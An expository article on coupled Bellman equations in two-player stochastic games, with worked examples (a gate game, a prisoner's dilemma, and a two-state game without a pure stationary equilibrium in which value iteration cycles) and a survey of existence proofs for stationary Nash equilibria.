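# Coupled Bellman equations in two-player stochastic games

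## Decision problems with one player and with two

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of two or more players who act repeatedly in a situation that their actions change. At each stage, the game is in one of several states. The players choose actions simultaneously, and those actions together determine what each player earns and how likely each state is to come next. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists applications from advertising and pricing to fisheries and game-playing programs.

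With a single player, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), and dynamic programming solves it. This method turns a problem about an endless future into one equation per state, the Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. With two players, each player has a Bellman equation that contains the other's strategy, which is why the equations are called "coupled". Much of what makes the one-player equation easy depends on there being no second player, so it helps to look at the one-player case first.

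### One player

An MDP has a finite set of states x and, in each state, a finite set of actions a. Taking action a in state x earns the reward r(x,a) and leads to state y with transition probability p(y|x,a). The reward and the transition probabilities don't depend on how the process reached x. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* gives the example of a country whose technology is at a high, medium or low level and which decides every year how much to invest. The medium level yields 6 billion dollars. If the country invests 2 billion of that, its reward is 4 billion and its technology rises to the high level with probability 3/5. If it invests only half a billion, its reward is 5.5 billion, but its technology falls to the low level with probability 3/5.

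The process never ends, so the player needs some way of adding up infinitely many rewards. The usual way is to use a discount factor β, with 0 ≤ β < 1. A reward that arrives t stages from now is multiplied by β^t. If no single reward is larger than M, the total can't be larger than M/(1 − β). We can think of β as patience. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) points out another reading, in which the player doesn't discount but the game stops after each stage with probability 1 − β, which gives the same expected total.

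Let v(x) be the most that the player can expect to earn in total, starting from x. The Bellman equation is

v(x) = max over a of [ r(x,a) + β Σ p(y|x,a) v(y) ]

where the sum runs over the next states y. The best total from x is the reward of the best first action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The unknown v stands on both sides, so this is a system of equations, one for each state, with a maximum inside each.

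Take β = 3/4 and two states. In state 1 the player either stays there and earns 1, or moves to state 2 and earns 0. In state 2 there is only one action, which earns 3 and leads back to state 1. The equations are

v(1) = max( 1 + ¾ v(1), ¾ v(2) )

v(2) = 3 + ¾ v(1)

Value iteration solves them by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess, and carrying on. From a guess of zero:

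| Round | v(1) | v(2) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.14 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 4.69 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 3.52 | 5.11 | 1.75 |
| Solution | 36/7 ≈ 5.14 | 48/7 ≈ 6.86 | 0 |

Round 1 counts no future rewards, so staying is better, with a value of 1 against 0 for moving. In round 2 staying is worth 1 + ¾ × 1 = 1.75 and moving is worth ¾ × 3 = 2.25, so moving is better, and it remains better in every later round. The maximum can therefore be dropped, and solving v(1) = ¾ v(2) together with v(2) = 3 + ¾ v(1) gives v(1) = 36/7 and v(2) = 48/7. As a check, staying once and then acting optimally would give 1 + ¾ × 36/7 = 34/7, which is slightly less than 36/7. Without this shortcut, value iteration needs 22 rounds to bring both values within 0.01 of the exact ones.

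From state 1, a player who always stays earns 1/(1 − β) and one who always moves earns 3β/(1 − β²), so moving is better only when the discount factor β is above 1/2. In another example from *Markov Decision Problems*, one action gives a reward of 10 now and 10 at the next stage, but then leads with probability 9/10 to a state where the reward is −100 at every stage forever. A player takes this action if sufficiently impatient, and otherwise chooses a steady reward of 5 per stage.

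The Bellman equation has only one solution because its right-hand side brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose v and w are two guesses, and d is the largest gap between them in any state. When both are put through the right-hand side, the rewards for any given action cancel in the difference, leaving β times an average of gaps that are each at most d. The two values of that action therefore differ by at most βd. Taking the maximum over actions can't widen this difference. If the best action under v is worth 10, the same action under w is worth at least 10 − βd, so the maximum under w is also at least 10 − βd. The same holds with v and w swapped, so the largest gap is now at most βd.

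If v and w both solved the equation, the right-hand side would leave both unchanged, so d, the largest difference between them, would be no larger than βd. Since β is below 1, d must be 0. A solution also exists, because the change from one round of value iteration to the next shrinks by at least the factor β each time, so the estimates converge to a solution. Mathematicians call a map with this shrinking property a contraction. In the example, the largest error shrinks by a factor of exactly 3/4 per round from round 1 on. The argument requires the rewards and transition probabilities for each action to be the same for both guesses, which is always true with one player but may not be true with an opponent whose behaviour depends on the values.

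No strategy, even one that remembers the whole past, can earn the player more than the solution of the Bellman equation. Neyman gives a short proof in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. The Bellman equation implies that, whatever the player does at a given stage, the expected reward plus β times the expected value of the next state is at most the value of the current state. Multiplying this inequality at stage t by β^t and summing over all stages cancels the intermediate values, so the total expected discounted reward is at most the value of the starting state. A player who picks a maximising action in every state turns each inequality into an equality and earns exactly v(x) in expectation.

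So the player loses nothing by using a stationary strategy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, regardless of the date or history. Machine-learning researchers call this a "policy". The player doesn't need to randomise, because one fixed action per state is enough, a result that Neyman credits to the statistician David Blackwell. Two histories that end in the same state have the same possible futures, so if the player does better after one of them, they can do equally well after the other by copying that behaviour.

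The value of a fixed stationary strategy solves a system of linear equations, because there is no maximum to take. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the strategy and r is the list of expected rewards, then v = (I − βP)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. Some sources scale values differently. Neyman multiplies every total by 1 − β, so that a reward of 1 at every stage has value 1, and the 36/7 above becomes 9/7. *Markov Decision Problems* does the same but writes λ for 1 − β and calls λ the discount factor.

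### Two players

A two-player stochastic game has the same states and discount factor as the one-player problem. In state x, player 1 chooses an action a^1 and player 2 chooses an action a^2, neither seeing the other's choice. Player i earns r^i(x,a^1,a^2), and the next state is y with probability p(y|x,a^1,a^2). The game is zero-sum if r^2 = −r^1 for every state and pair of actions, while a general-sum game has no such restriction.

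Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*. According to Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, it was the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's players had exactly opposed interests, and every stage had a positive chance of ending the game, which discounted later payoffs as β does here.

The MDP is the special case where player 2 has nothing to decide; *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* calls such a player a dummy. If there is instead a single state and β = 0, the model is an ordinary game in which only the present stage counts.

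We can show the effect of a second player by adding a gate between the two states of the earlier example. Whenever the process is in state 1, player 2 either leaves the gate open or shuts it. If player 1 tries to move while the gate is shut, player 1 earns 0 and remains in state 1. Everything else is as before. We specify player 2's rewards below.

Each player now has a strategy, π^1 or π^2. A stationary strategy is pure if it picks one action for certain in each state and mixed if it randomises. The two players randomise independently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that writers on stochastic games usually say "positional" for stationary strategies and "behavioral" for strategies that depend on the history.

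Once both strategies are fixed, each player has an expected discounted total from each state. This is v^i(x), the value of the pair of strategies to player i. Suppose player 1 always tries to move and player 2 shuts the gate half the time. Then an attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and player 1's values satisfy

v^1(1) = ¾ ( ½ v^1(1) + ½ v^1(2) )

v^1(2) = 3 + ¾ v^1(1)

which gives 36/11 ≈ 3.27 in state 1 and 60/11 ≈ 5.45 in state 2. Player 1 would do better to give up on the gate and always stay, which is worth 4 in state 1 and 6 in state 2.

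A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other. If the other player's strategy is stationary, finding a best response means solving an MDP, as lecture notes from MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) spell out. Player 1 averages the rewards and the transition probabilities over what player 2 does:

averaged reward of a^1 in x = Σ π^2(a^2|x) r^1(x,a^1,a^2)

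averaged probability of y = Σ π^2(a^2|x) p(y|x,a^1,a^2)

with both sums running over a^2. From player 1's side the opponent has become part of the scenery, and everything in the one-player theory applies, including the contraction argument. For the gate, let q be the probability that player 2 shuts it. If player 1's plan is to stay for ever, one attempt at moving is worth ¾ (4q + 6(1 − q)), and this beats 4 when q is below 1/3. So player 1's best response is to move if q is less than 1/3 and to stay if it is more. At exactly 1/3 both actions are equally good, and so is any mixture of them.

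Of course player 2 is choosing a best response too. A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950 and proved to exist very generally, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) recall in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In a stochastic game the useful version is the stationary Nash equilibrium: both strategies are stationary, and each is a best response to the other from every state. In symbols, for player 1,

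v^1(x) under (π^1, π^2) ≥ v^1(x) under (σ, π^2), for every state x and every alternative strategy σ

and the same for player 2 with the roles swapped. It makes no difference whether σ may depend on the history, because against a stationary opponent player 1 is solving an MDP, and some stationary strategy is already the best there. At least one such equilibrium always exists when the numbers of players, states and actions are finite and β is below 1. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, credit the general proof to Fink and to Takahashi, both in 1964.

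If player 2 also receives rewards and the gate game is zero-sum, "player 1 always stays, player 2 always shuts the gate" is an equilibrium. Player 1 can't get through, and player 2 can't reduce what player 1 earns by staying. "Player 1 always stays, player 2 always leaves the gate open" is not an equilibrium, even though player 1 never uses the gate and both players earn the same amounts as before. With the gate open, player 1 would earn 36/7 by moving but earns only 4 by staying.

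Adding a fee of 1/2 that player 2 pays to nobody each time they shut the gate makes the game general-sum and removes every equilibrium in pure strategies. If player 1 always stays, player 2 leaves the gate open to save the fee. Player 1 then wants to move, which makes shutting the gate worth the fee to player 2, and once player 2 shuts it, player 1 goes back to staying. Both players therefore have to randomise. In the one-player theory, a fixed action in each state was always good enough, but Neyman notes that this guarantee fails even for zero-sum stochastic games.

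In equilibrium, the probability with which each player acts depends only on the other player's rewards. Player 1 will randomise only if staying and moving are equally good, so player 2 must shut the gate with probability 1/3. Player 1 must move with probability about 0.36, which makes player 2 indifferent about paying the fee.

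## How a Nash equilibrium becomes two linked equations

The definition of a stationary Nash equilibrium compares each player's strategy with infinitely many alternatives. Dynamic programming reduces this to a finite list of conditions, one for each player, state and action. Averaging over the other player's actions gives an equation for each player, and an equilibrium must satisfy both equations.

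### Two best responses at once

If player 2 sticks to a stationary strategy π^2, player 1 faces the averaged MDP of the previous section. Its rewards and transition probabilities use the same weights, so its Bellman equation fits under a single sum over a^2:

v^1(x) = max over a^1 of Σ π^2(a^2|x) [ r^1(x,a^1,a^2) + β Σ p(y|x,a^1,a^2) v^1(y) ]

The inner sum runs over the next states y. The optimal strategies of this MDP are exactly player 1's best responses to π^2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies this correspondence as exact as long as the opponent doesn't change. As in any MDP, at least one of these best responses is stationary and pure.

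The same steps with the roles swapped give player 2's equation:

v^2(x) = max over a^2 of Σ π^1(a^1|x) [ r^2(x,a^1,a^2) + β Σ p(y|x,a^1,a^2) v^2(y) ]

These are the coupled Bellman equations. Neither equation alone restricts the strategies, since for any π^2 some v^1 solves the first, and for any π^1 some v^2 solves the second. The equilibrium condition is that, in every state, π^1 attains the maximum in the first equation and π^2 attains the maximum in the second. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, expressed this as the requirement that when every player optimises against the others' strategies, the result is the same set of strategies.

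Any v^1, v^2, π^1 and π^2 that pass this test form an equilibrium. When player 2 uses π^2, player 1 faces an MDP whose Bellman equation v^1 solves, so no strategy of player 1 can earn more than v^1(x) from state x, and π^1 earns exactly v^1(x). Takahashi (1964) proved this step in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* by applying the one-stage inequality repeatedly, much as in Neyman's one-player proof.

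Player 2's strategy π^2 affects player 1's maximisation in three ways. It sets the weights on today's rewards and the odds of each next state. Prasad and Bhatnagar (2015), in *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give these two effects as the reason the equations are coupled. Third, π^2 affects every v^1(y), because what player 1 can earn from y onwards depends on what player 2 will do there and in all later states. In the gate game, neither player has a choice in state 2, yet v^1(2) is 48/7 ≈ 6.86 if player 2 always leaves the gate open and 6 if player 2 always shuts it.

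If the players' current actions did not affect the next state, their discounted future rewards would not depend on those actions. The players could then consider only current rewards and treat each state as a separate one-shot game.

### The marginal value of an action

Most of the right-hand side of each equation is the same calculation repeated for every action, so it helps to give it a name. The marginal value of an action is

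Q^i(x,a^i) = E [ r^i(x,a^1,a^2) + β Σ p(y|x,a^1,a^2) v^i(y) ]

where the expectation E is over the other player's action, drawn from the other player's strategy in state x. It is what player i can expect in total from taking a^i now and earning v^i from the next state on.

In the gate game, let q again be the probability that player 2 shuts the gate. For any q of 1/3 or more, player 1's values are 4 in state 1 and 6 in state 2. In state 1 this gives:

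| Player 1's action | Gate open | Gate shut | Average at q = 1/2 | Average at q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Move | 4.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 4 |

The columns for an open and a shut gate hold the joint-action values Q^1(x,a^1,a^2), where both actions are given. The averages are the marginal values, a term from statistics, where a marginal distribution is what remains after summing over the other variable. Economists use "marginal" differently, for the effect of a small increase, though the two ideas are related here.

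A joint-action value depends on the other player's strategy because only player 2's current action is fixed, and v^1 still depends on what player 2 does later. If player 2 never shut the gate, the entry for moving through an open gate would be 5.14 instead of 4.5.

Joint-action values contain more information than marginal ones. If each player has ten actions, each has 100 joint-action values per state and 10 marginal values. The marginal values are enough for a player to choose a response to the opponent's current strategy. The joint-action values of both players in a state form the payoffs of a one-shot game, which Ozdaglar and colleagues call the auxiliary stage game. At a stationary equilibrium, the players' mixed actions in each state are a Nash equilibrium of this game.

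With this notation, Prasad and Bhatnagar write the equilibrium condition for each player as

v^i(x) = max over mixes π^i(·|x) of Σ π^i(a^i|x) Q^i(x,a^i)

This allows player i to randomise, but the best mix does no better than the best single action, since a weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it. At q = 1/2, always staying is worth 4, and any plan that puts some probability on moving is worth less. So v^i(x) is simply the largest of the marginal values, and two conditions follow for every player and state:

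Q^i(x,a^i) ≤ v^i(x) for every action

Q^i(x,a^i) = v^i(x) for every action that player i uses with positive probability

The second holds because v^i(x) is the average of the marginal values under player i's own mixed strategy. If no marginal value were above v^i(x) and one with positive probability were below it, the average would be less than v^i(x), which is a contradiction.

The last column of the table illustrates the second condition. In the mixed equilibrium of the gate game, player 1 uses both actions, and both are worth 4.

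The difference Q^i(x,a^i) − v^i(x) is the Bellman error of the action. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, prove that a strategy pair is a stationary Nash equilibrium if and only if there are state values for which no Bellman error is positive and each action's probability times its Bellman error is zero. Both conditions are necessary. For example, "player 1 always stays, player 2 always leaves the gate open" meets the second condition but is not an equilibrium. With values computed from these strategies, the actions in use have zero error, as they would for any pair of pure strategies. The first condition fails because moving has a marginal value of 4.5 against a state value of 4, an error of +0.5. The two conditions also let us treat the search for an equilibrium as a minimisation problem.

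Each condition compares a player's current strategy with taking one different action in one state and then returning to the strategy. If no such change helps, no plan with more changes does either, so the conditions are sufficient for equilibrium. For a game with ten states and three actions per player, this means checking 60 inequalities, while each player has 3^10 = 59,049 pure stationary strategies.

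The errors also bound how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. If every error is at most ε, a player can gain at most ε/(1 − β) by deviating, because the player gains at most ε per stage and discounts later gains. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) use a version of this fact in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* to recognise approximate equilibria. In the example, the error of 0.5 gives a bound of 2, and the true gain from always moving through the open gate is 36/7 − 4 ≈ 1.14.

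### What the second player takes away

Fink's first theorem extends the contraction argument to all players at once. For every fixed set of strategies, the right-hand sides of their equations together form a contraction. The players can have different discount factors, and the largest one determines the rate of contraction.

The one-player proof no longer works once the opponent reacts. In that proof, the rewards cancelled when we compared two guesses because both guesses went through the same equation. If a different guess leads player 2 to act differently, player 1's averaged rewards and transition probabilities also change, and the discount factor does not shrink that part of the difference.

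In the gate game with the fee of 1/2 for shutting the gate, for example, player 1's best response is to always move if player 2 shuts the gate with probability 0.33, and to always stay if that probability is 0.34. Player 1's own value barely changes, from 4.01 to 4. But player 2's best response to a player 1 who always moves is to always shut the gate, for a total of −2, while the best response to one who always stays is to leave the gate open, for a total of −4. So a change of 0.01 in player 2's strategy changes player 1's reply, which lowers the most player 2 can earn by 2.

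There may also be several solutions. Suppose that there is only one state, that β = 3/4, and that the players choose between two meeting places, A and B. If both choose A, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose B, it's the other way round, and if they miss each other they earn nothing. The coupled equations have three solutions:

| Equilibrium | v^1 | v^2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 8 | 4 |
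| Both always choose B | 4 | 8 |
| Each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

A one-player problem can have several optimal strategies, but they all have the same value. Here the solutions have different values, and the players disagree about which is best. Garrido-Merchán points out that this complicates any attempt to adapt value iteration. If we replace the maximum in each state with the equilibrium value of the one-shot game there, we need a rule for choosing among the equilibria, and all players must follow it. Even then, the resulting map is generally not a contraction.

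Third, knowing which actions the players use no longer makes the equations linear, because player 1's marginal values contain products of the unknowns π^2 and v^1. In the gate game, the probability m with which player 1 moves satisfies m² + (3/2)m = 2/3, so m = (√177 − 9)/12 ≈ 0.36. This is irrational, although every reward and transition probability in the game is rational, which can't happen with one player. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) constructs three-player games with no rational equilibrium, even though only one player acts in each state.

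We can get a contraction back if we only try to bound the equilibrium values, not compute them exactly. In *Bounding Fixed Points of Set-based Bellman Operator and Nash Equilibria*, Li, Adjé and colleagues (2020) let the cost in an MDP range over a set and apply the Bellman operator to sets of value functions instead of single ones. This map is a contraction with a unique fixed point, which is a set of value functions. For games in which only one player controls the transitions, they show that this set contains the values of all Nash equilibria. A similar bound holds in the gate game, where player 1's best response to any stationary strategy of player 2 earns between 4 and 36/7 from state 1. Player 1's value from state 1 must therefore be in that range in every stationary equilibrium. Such bounds can be wide, and they don't give the equilibrium strategies.

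### Why a solution exists anyway

Without a contraction, it isn't obvious that the coupled equations have a solution. Fink and Takahashi proved, in separate articles, that a solution always exists for finite games with discounting.

Fink's proof starts from an arbitrary pair of strategies. With the other player's strategy held fixed, each player's equation has a unique solution by the contraction argument, and these solutions vary continuously with the strategies. For each starting pair, Fink collects all the pairs of stationary strategies that attain the maxima, which are the best responses in every state. Ties may produce many such pairs, but any blend of two optimal mixes is also optimal, so the set is convex. If a sequence of starting pairs converges and a corresponding sequence of best responses also converges, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit of the starting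 pairs.

By Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a set-valued map with these properties, on a closed, bounded and convex region, has a point that belongs to the set the map assigns to it. Here, that point is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

In the gate game, both players' best responses can be drawn in a square with q on the horizontal axis and m, the probability that player 1 moves, on the vertical axis. Player 1's best response drops from m = 1 to m = 0 at q = 1/3, where every m in between is also a best response, so its graph is an unbroken line with a vertical segment. Player 2's best response has the same kind of shape and switches at m ≈ 0.36. Two such lines inside a square have to cross. Without mixed strategies, each line would have a gap where the best response switches, and the lines could pass through these gaps without meeting.

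Takahashi allowed the players to choose from a continuous range of actions, such as a price or a quantity, and used a more general fixed-point theorem due to Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. His map updates values and strategies together, so he doesn't have to solve an MDP first. Every stage has a positive chance of ending the game, which takes the place of a discount factor.

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford found a more elementary route with the help of Bellman errors. They compute the values of the current strategies, and then raise the probability of every action with a positive error:

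new π^i(a^i|x) = ( π^i(a^i|x) + error⁺ ) / ( 1 + sum of error⁺ over all actions )

where error⁺ is the Bellman error of the action if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is one new strategy instead of a set, and it varies continuously with the old one, so Brouwer's theorem applies, which is the basic result that a continuous map of such a region into itself leaves some point where it is.

A fixed point of the map must be an equilibrium. Suppose some action in x had a positive error. The errors average to zero under the player's own mix, so some action in use has an error of zero or less. Its numerator stays the same while the denominator rises above 1, so its probability falls and the point is not fixed. For "always stay, always open", the map takes player 1 from never moving to moving with probability 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. The proof shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way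 to reach it, and applying the map repeatedly need not lead to an equilibrium.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a proof for a broader class of games, in which the players' aims need not be sums of rewards. A player might want to visit all states about equally often, or to imitate an expert's pattern of visits. In such a game, a blend of two best responses can fail to be a best response, so Fink's use of Kakutani's theorem doesn't work.

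They look instead at how each player's total changes when that player shifts a little probability from one action to another. In an ordinary stochastic game, the slope for an action in state x is its marginal value multiplied by the discounted number of visits to x. If no small shift raises either player's total to first order, and the players visit every state, then each player already puts all probability on actions with the highest marginal value, which is the equilibrium condition. This equivalence needs proof because a player's total is not always a concave function of their strategy, and a non-concave function can have no upward slope at a point far from its maximum. Barakat and colleagues prove that the equivalence also holds for their wider class. The map that takes a step along the slopes and then returns to the nearest valid probabilities is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem again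 guarantees a fixed point.

For ordinary stochastic games, this adds no equilibria to Fink's, but it shows that they are the resting points of a simple learning process. The convergence guarantees cover only games in which a single function gives every player's gain from changing strategy, so in other games the process may not settle.

The existence theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, and *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* notes that pure strategies may not be enough even when the players never act simultaneously. With a general infinite set of states, a stationary equilibrium may not exist, as *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) recounts.

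The theorem also depends on discounting. For very patient players, game theorists study "uniform" equilibria, whose strategies remain approximately optimal however far ahead the players look. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. According to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026), the question is still open for three or more players.

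### Equilibria that rest on threats

The coupled equations miss the equilibria in which the players' own strategies depend on the history, and these can be much better for everyone.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, with one state that repeats forever. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. β is again 3/4. With a single state, the future term in the marginal value is the same for both actions, so defecting is always better, by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. In the only solution of the coupled equations, both players always defect, and each gets a value of 4.

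Now suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − β) = 12. A player who defects gets 5 once and then a future worth 4, for a total of 5 + ¾ × 4 = 8. So neither wants to defect, and both earn three times what the equations allow. The threat is credible because permanent defection is itself an equilibrium once someone has defected. The coupled equations can't describe these strategies because they assign one value to each state, and here the same state is worth 12 or 4 depending on what happened before.

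Folk theorems show how much this leaves out. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any payoffs the game can produce are the payoffs of some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold them to. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) contrasts this with the stationary equilibria of a game with one state, which give only the equilibrium payoffs of the one-shot game. Folk theorems also exist for games with more than one state. *Jeux stochastiques et contrôle de puissance distribué* (2011), a French paper on distributed power control, uses one for stochastic games in which all players receive the same public signal.

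A folk theorem allows so many equilibria that it predicts very little, which is one reason to study stationary equilibria even where better outcomes exist. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* mentions their conceptual and computational simplicity.

The equations can still account for some threats if the state includes the memory those threats depend on. If the prisoner's dilemma has one state for "nobody has defected yet" and another for "somebody has", the strategies above become stationary, and the values 12 and 4 solve the coupled equations of the larger game. Garrido-Merchán similarly treats tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action. A player facing tit-for-tat has an MDP with two states, one for each action the opponent could take next. At β = 0.6, the best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. Starting from the state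 where the opponent will cooperate next, this is worth 7.81, while steady cooperation is worth 7.5. With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat is a best response to itself only when β is at least 2/3.

However, the modeller has to decide in advance what the players will remember, and the number of states grows quickly as they remember more. With two actions per player, remembering the last k rounds multiplies the number of states by 4^k.

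## A two-state game solved by hand, and what value iteration does to it

Value iteration extends to two players if we add a rule for choosing an equilibrium in each state. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) built a game small enough that we can solve its coupled equations by hand. They proved that value iteration starting from a guess of zero never reaches the solution, whichever rule we use.

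The game has two states, and only one player has a choice in each. In state 1, player 1 can keep the game there or send it to state 2. In state 2, player 2 can keep it there or send it back. The discount factor β is 3/4, and the rewards are:

| State | Who chooses | Action | Next state | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Keep | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Player 1 | Send | 2 | 0 | 3 |
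| 2 | Player 2 | Keep | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Send | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 does best while player 2 keeps the game in state 2. Player 2 earns most when player 1 sends the game there, so player 2 has a reason to send it back to state 1 and hope that player 1 sends it again.

### Best responses that go round in a circle

If both players always keep, player 1 earns 1 at every stage from state 1, which is worth 4. Sending the game to state 2, where player 2 would keep it forever, is worth ¾ × 12 = 9, so player 1 switches to sending.

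Player 2 now faces the one-player example from the first section, with the state names swapped. Keeping forever is worth 4 from state 2, while sending the game back every time is worth 36/7 ≈ 5.14, so player 2 also switches to sending. Player 1 then earns nothing, because the game comes straight back each time, and returns to keeping. Sending is now worth nothing to player 2 either, since the game would stay in state 1 forever. Player 2 therefore returns to keeping, and both players are using their original strategies again.

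| Player 1 | Player 2 | v^1(1) | v^2(2) | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 4 | 4 | Player 1, from 4 to 9 |
| Send | Keep | 9 | 4 | Player 2, from 4 to 5.14 |
| Send | Send | 0 | 5.14 | Player 1, from 0 to 4 |
| Keep | Send | 4 | 0 | Player 2, from 0 to 4 |

There are no other pairs of pure strategies, so the game has no pure stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues call it a NoSDE game (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". Their definition covers two-player games with two states and deterministic transitions, in which the players never choose at the same time and each has at most two actions per state.

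They find it surprising that such games exist. In a game like matching pennies, players move simultaneously and randomise so that their opponents can't guess their moves. Here there is nothing to guess, because both players know the state and only one of them acts.

### Solving the equations

Let m be the probability that player 1 sends in state 1, and q the probability that player 2 sends in state 2. The coupled Bellman equations are, for player 1,

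v^1(1) = max( 1 + ¾ v^1(1), ¾ v^1(2) )

v^1(2) = (1 − q)( 3 + ¾ v^1(2) ) + q × ¾ v^1(1)

and for player 2,

v^2(2) = max( 1 + ¾ v^2(2), ¾ v^2(1) )

v^2(1) = m( 3 + ¾ v^2(2) ) + (1 − m) × ¾ v^2(1)

Each pure strategy has exactly one best response, which is also pure. So if either player didn't randomise in equilibrium, the equilibrium would be one of the four pairs in the table. None of those pairs is an equilibrium, so both players randomise, and keeping and sending must be equally good for each of them.

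For player 1, this means that both terms inside the maximum equal v^1(1). From v^1(1) = 1 + ¾ v^1(1) we get v^1(1) = 4, and from ¾ v^1(2) = 4 we get v^1(2) = 16/3. The remaining equation of player 1 has to produce this 16/3. In state 2, player 1 expects 3 + 4 = 7 if player 2 keeps and ¾ × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends, so

7(1 − q) + 3q = 16/3

which gives q = 5/12.

The same steps for player 2 give v^2(2) = 4 and v^2(1) = 16/3. In state 1, player 2 expects 3 + 3 = 6 if player 1 sends and 4 if player 1 keeps, so 6m + 4(1 − m) = 16/3 and m = 2/3. Each step allowed only one value, so this is the only stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every NoSDE game has exactly one.

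As in the gate game, each player's equation determines the other's probability. If player 1's reward for keeping rises from 1 to 1.2, player 1 still sends with probability 2/3 in the new equilibrium, because player 2's equation hasn't changed. Player 2's probability of sending falls from 5/12 to 1/3, because state 2 has to become more attractive to player 1 to offset the better reward in state 1.

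The equilibrium isn't a good outcome for either player. Each earns 4 from their own state, which is what they would get by keeping for ever. If player 1 always sent and player 2 always kept, player 1 would earn 9 from state 1 and 12 from state 2, and player 2 would earn 6 and 4. Neither player would be worse off than in the equilibrium from either state, but player 2 would then gain by switching to sending.

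### Value iteration with a second player

To run value iteration on a general-sum game, we start with a guess of both players' values in every state and repeat three steps:

1. Compute both players' joint-action values from the current guess.
2. Treat these as the payoffs of a one-shot game in each state, and choose an equilibrium of it.
3. Take each player's expected payoff at that equilibrium as the new value of the state.

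With one player, the second step is just picking the best action. With two, Zinkevich and colleagues allow any rule for choosing among the equilibria. In the keep-or-send game, only one player decides in each state, so the equilibrium is whatever that player prefers, and the rules can differ only when two actions tie.

Starting from zero, player 1 prefers keeping in round 1 (1 against 0), and so does player 2. In round 2, keeping is worth 1.75 to player 1 and sending is worth ¾ × 3 = 2.25, so player 1 sends, and so on:

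| Round | Choice in state 1 | Choice in state 2 | v^1(1) | v^2(1) | v^1(2) | v^2(2) | v^1(2) − v^1(1) | v^2(1) − v^2(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | Send | Keep | 2.25 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Send | Send | 3.94 | 4.31 | 1.69 | 2.81 | −2.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Keep | Send | 3.95 | 3.23 | 2.95 | 3.23 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | Keep | Keep | 3.96 | 2.43 | 5.21 | 3.43 | 1.25 | −1 |
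| 6 | Keep | Keep | 3.97 | 1.82 | 6.91 | 3.57 | 2.94 | −1.75 |
| 7 | Send | Keep | 5.18 | 5.68 | 8.18 | 3.68 | 3 | 2 |

In rounds 3 to 6, v^1(1) rises slowly towards the correct value of 4, but in round 7 it jumps to 5.18 and does not converge to 4 afterwards.

The last two columns, which give each player's advantage from being in the other player's state, show why. Player 1 sends when ¾ v^1(2) is larger than 1 + ¾ v^1(1), that is, when this advantage is above 4/3. The same threshold applies to player 2. The two advantages therefore determine both the choices in the next round and the next two advantages. After round 7 they are 3 and 2, as they were after round 2, so the choices of rounds 3 to 7 repeat for ever in a five-round cycle.

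At the equilibrium, both advantages are exactly 4/3. The run never reaches that point, and it never produces a tie that a selection rule would have to break. It comes closest to a tie in round 6, where player 1 prefers keeping by 1/16, and this recurs every five rounds. Averaging over the rounds doesn't recover the equilibrium either. Player 1 sends in two rounds out of five rather than the equilibrium's two out of three, and v^1(1) averages nearly 6 in the long run.

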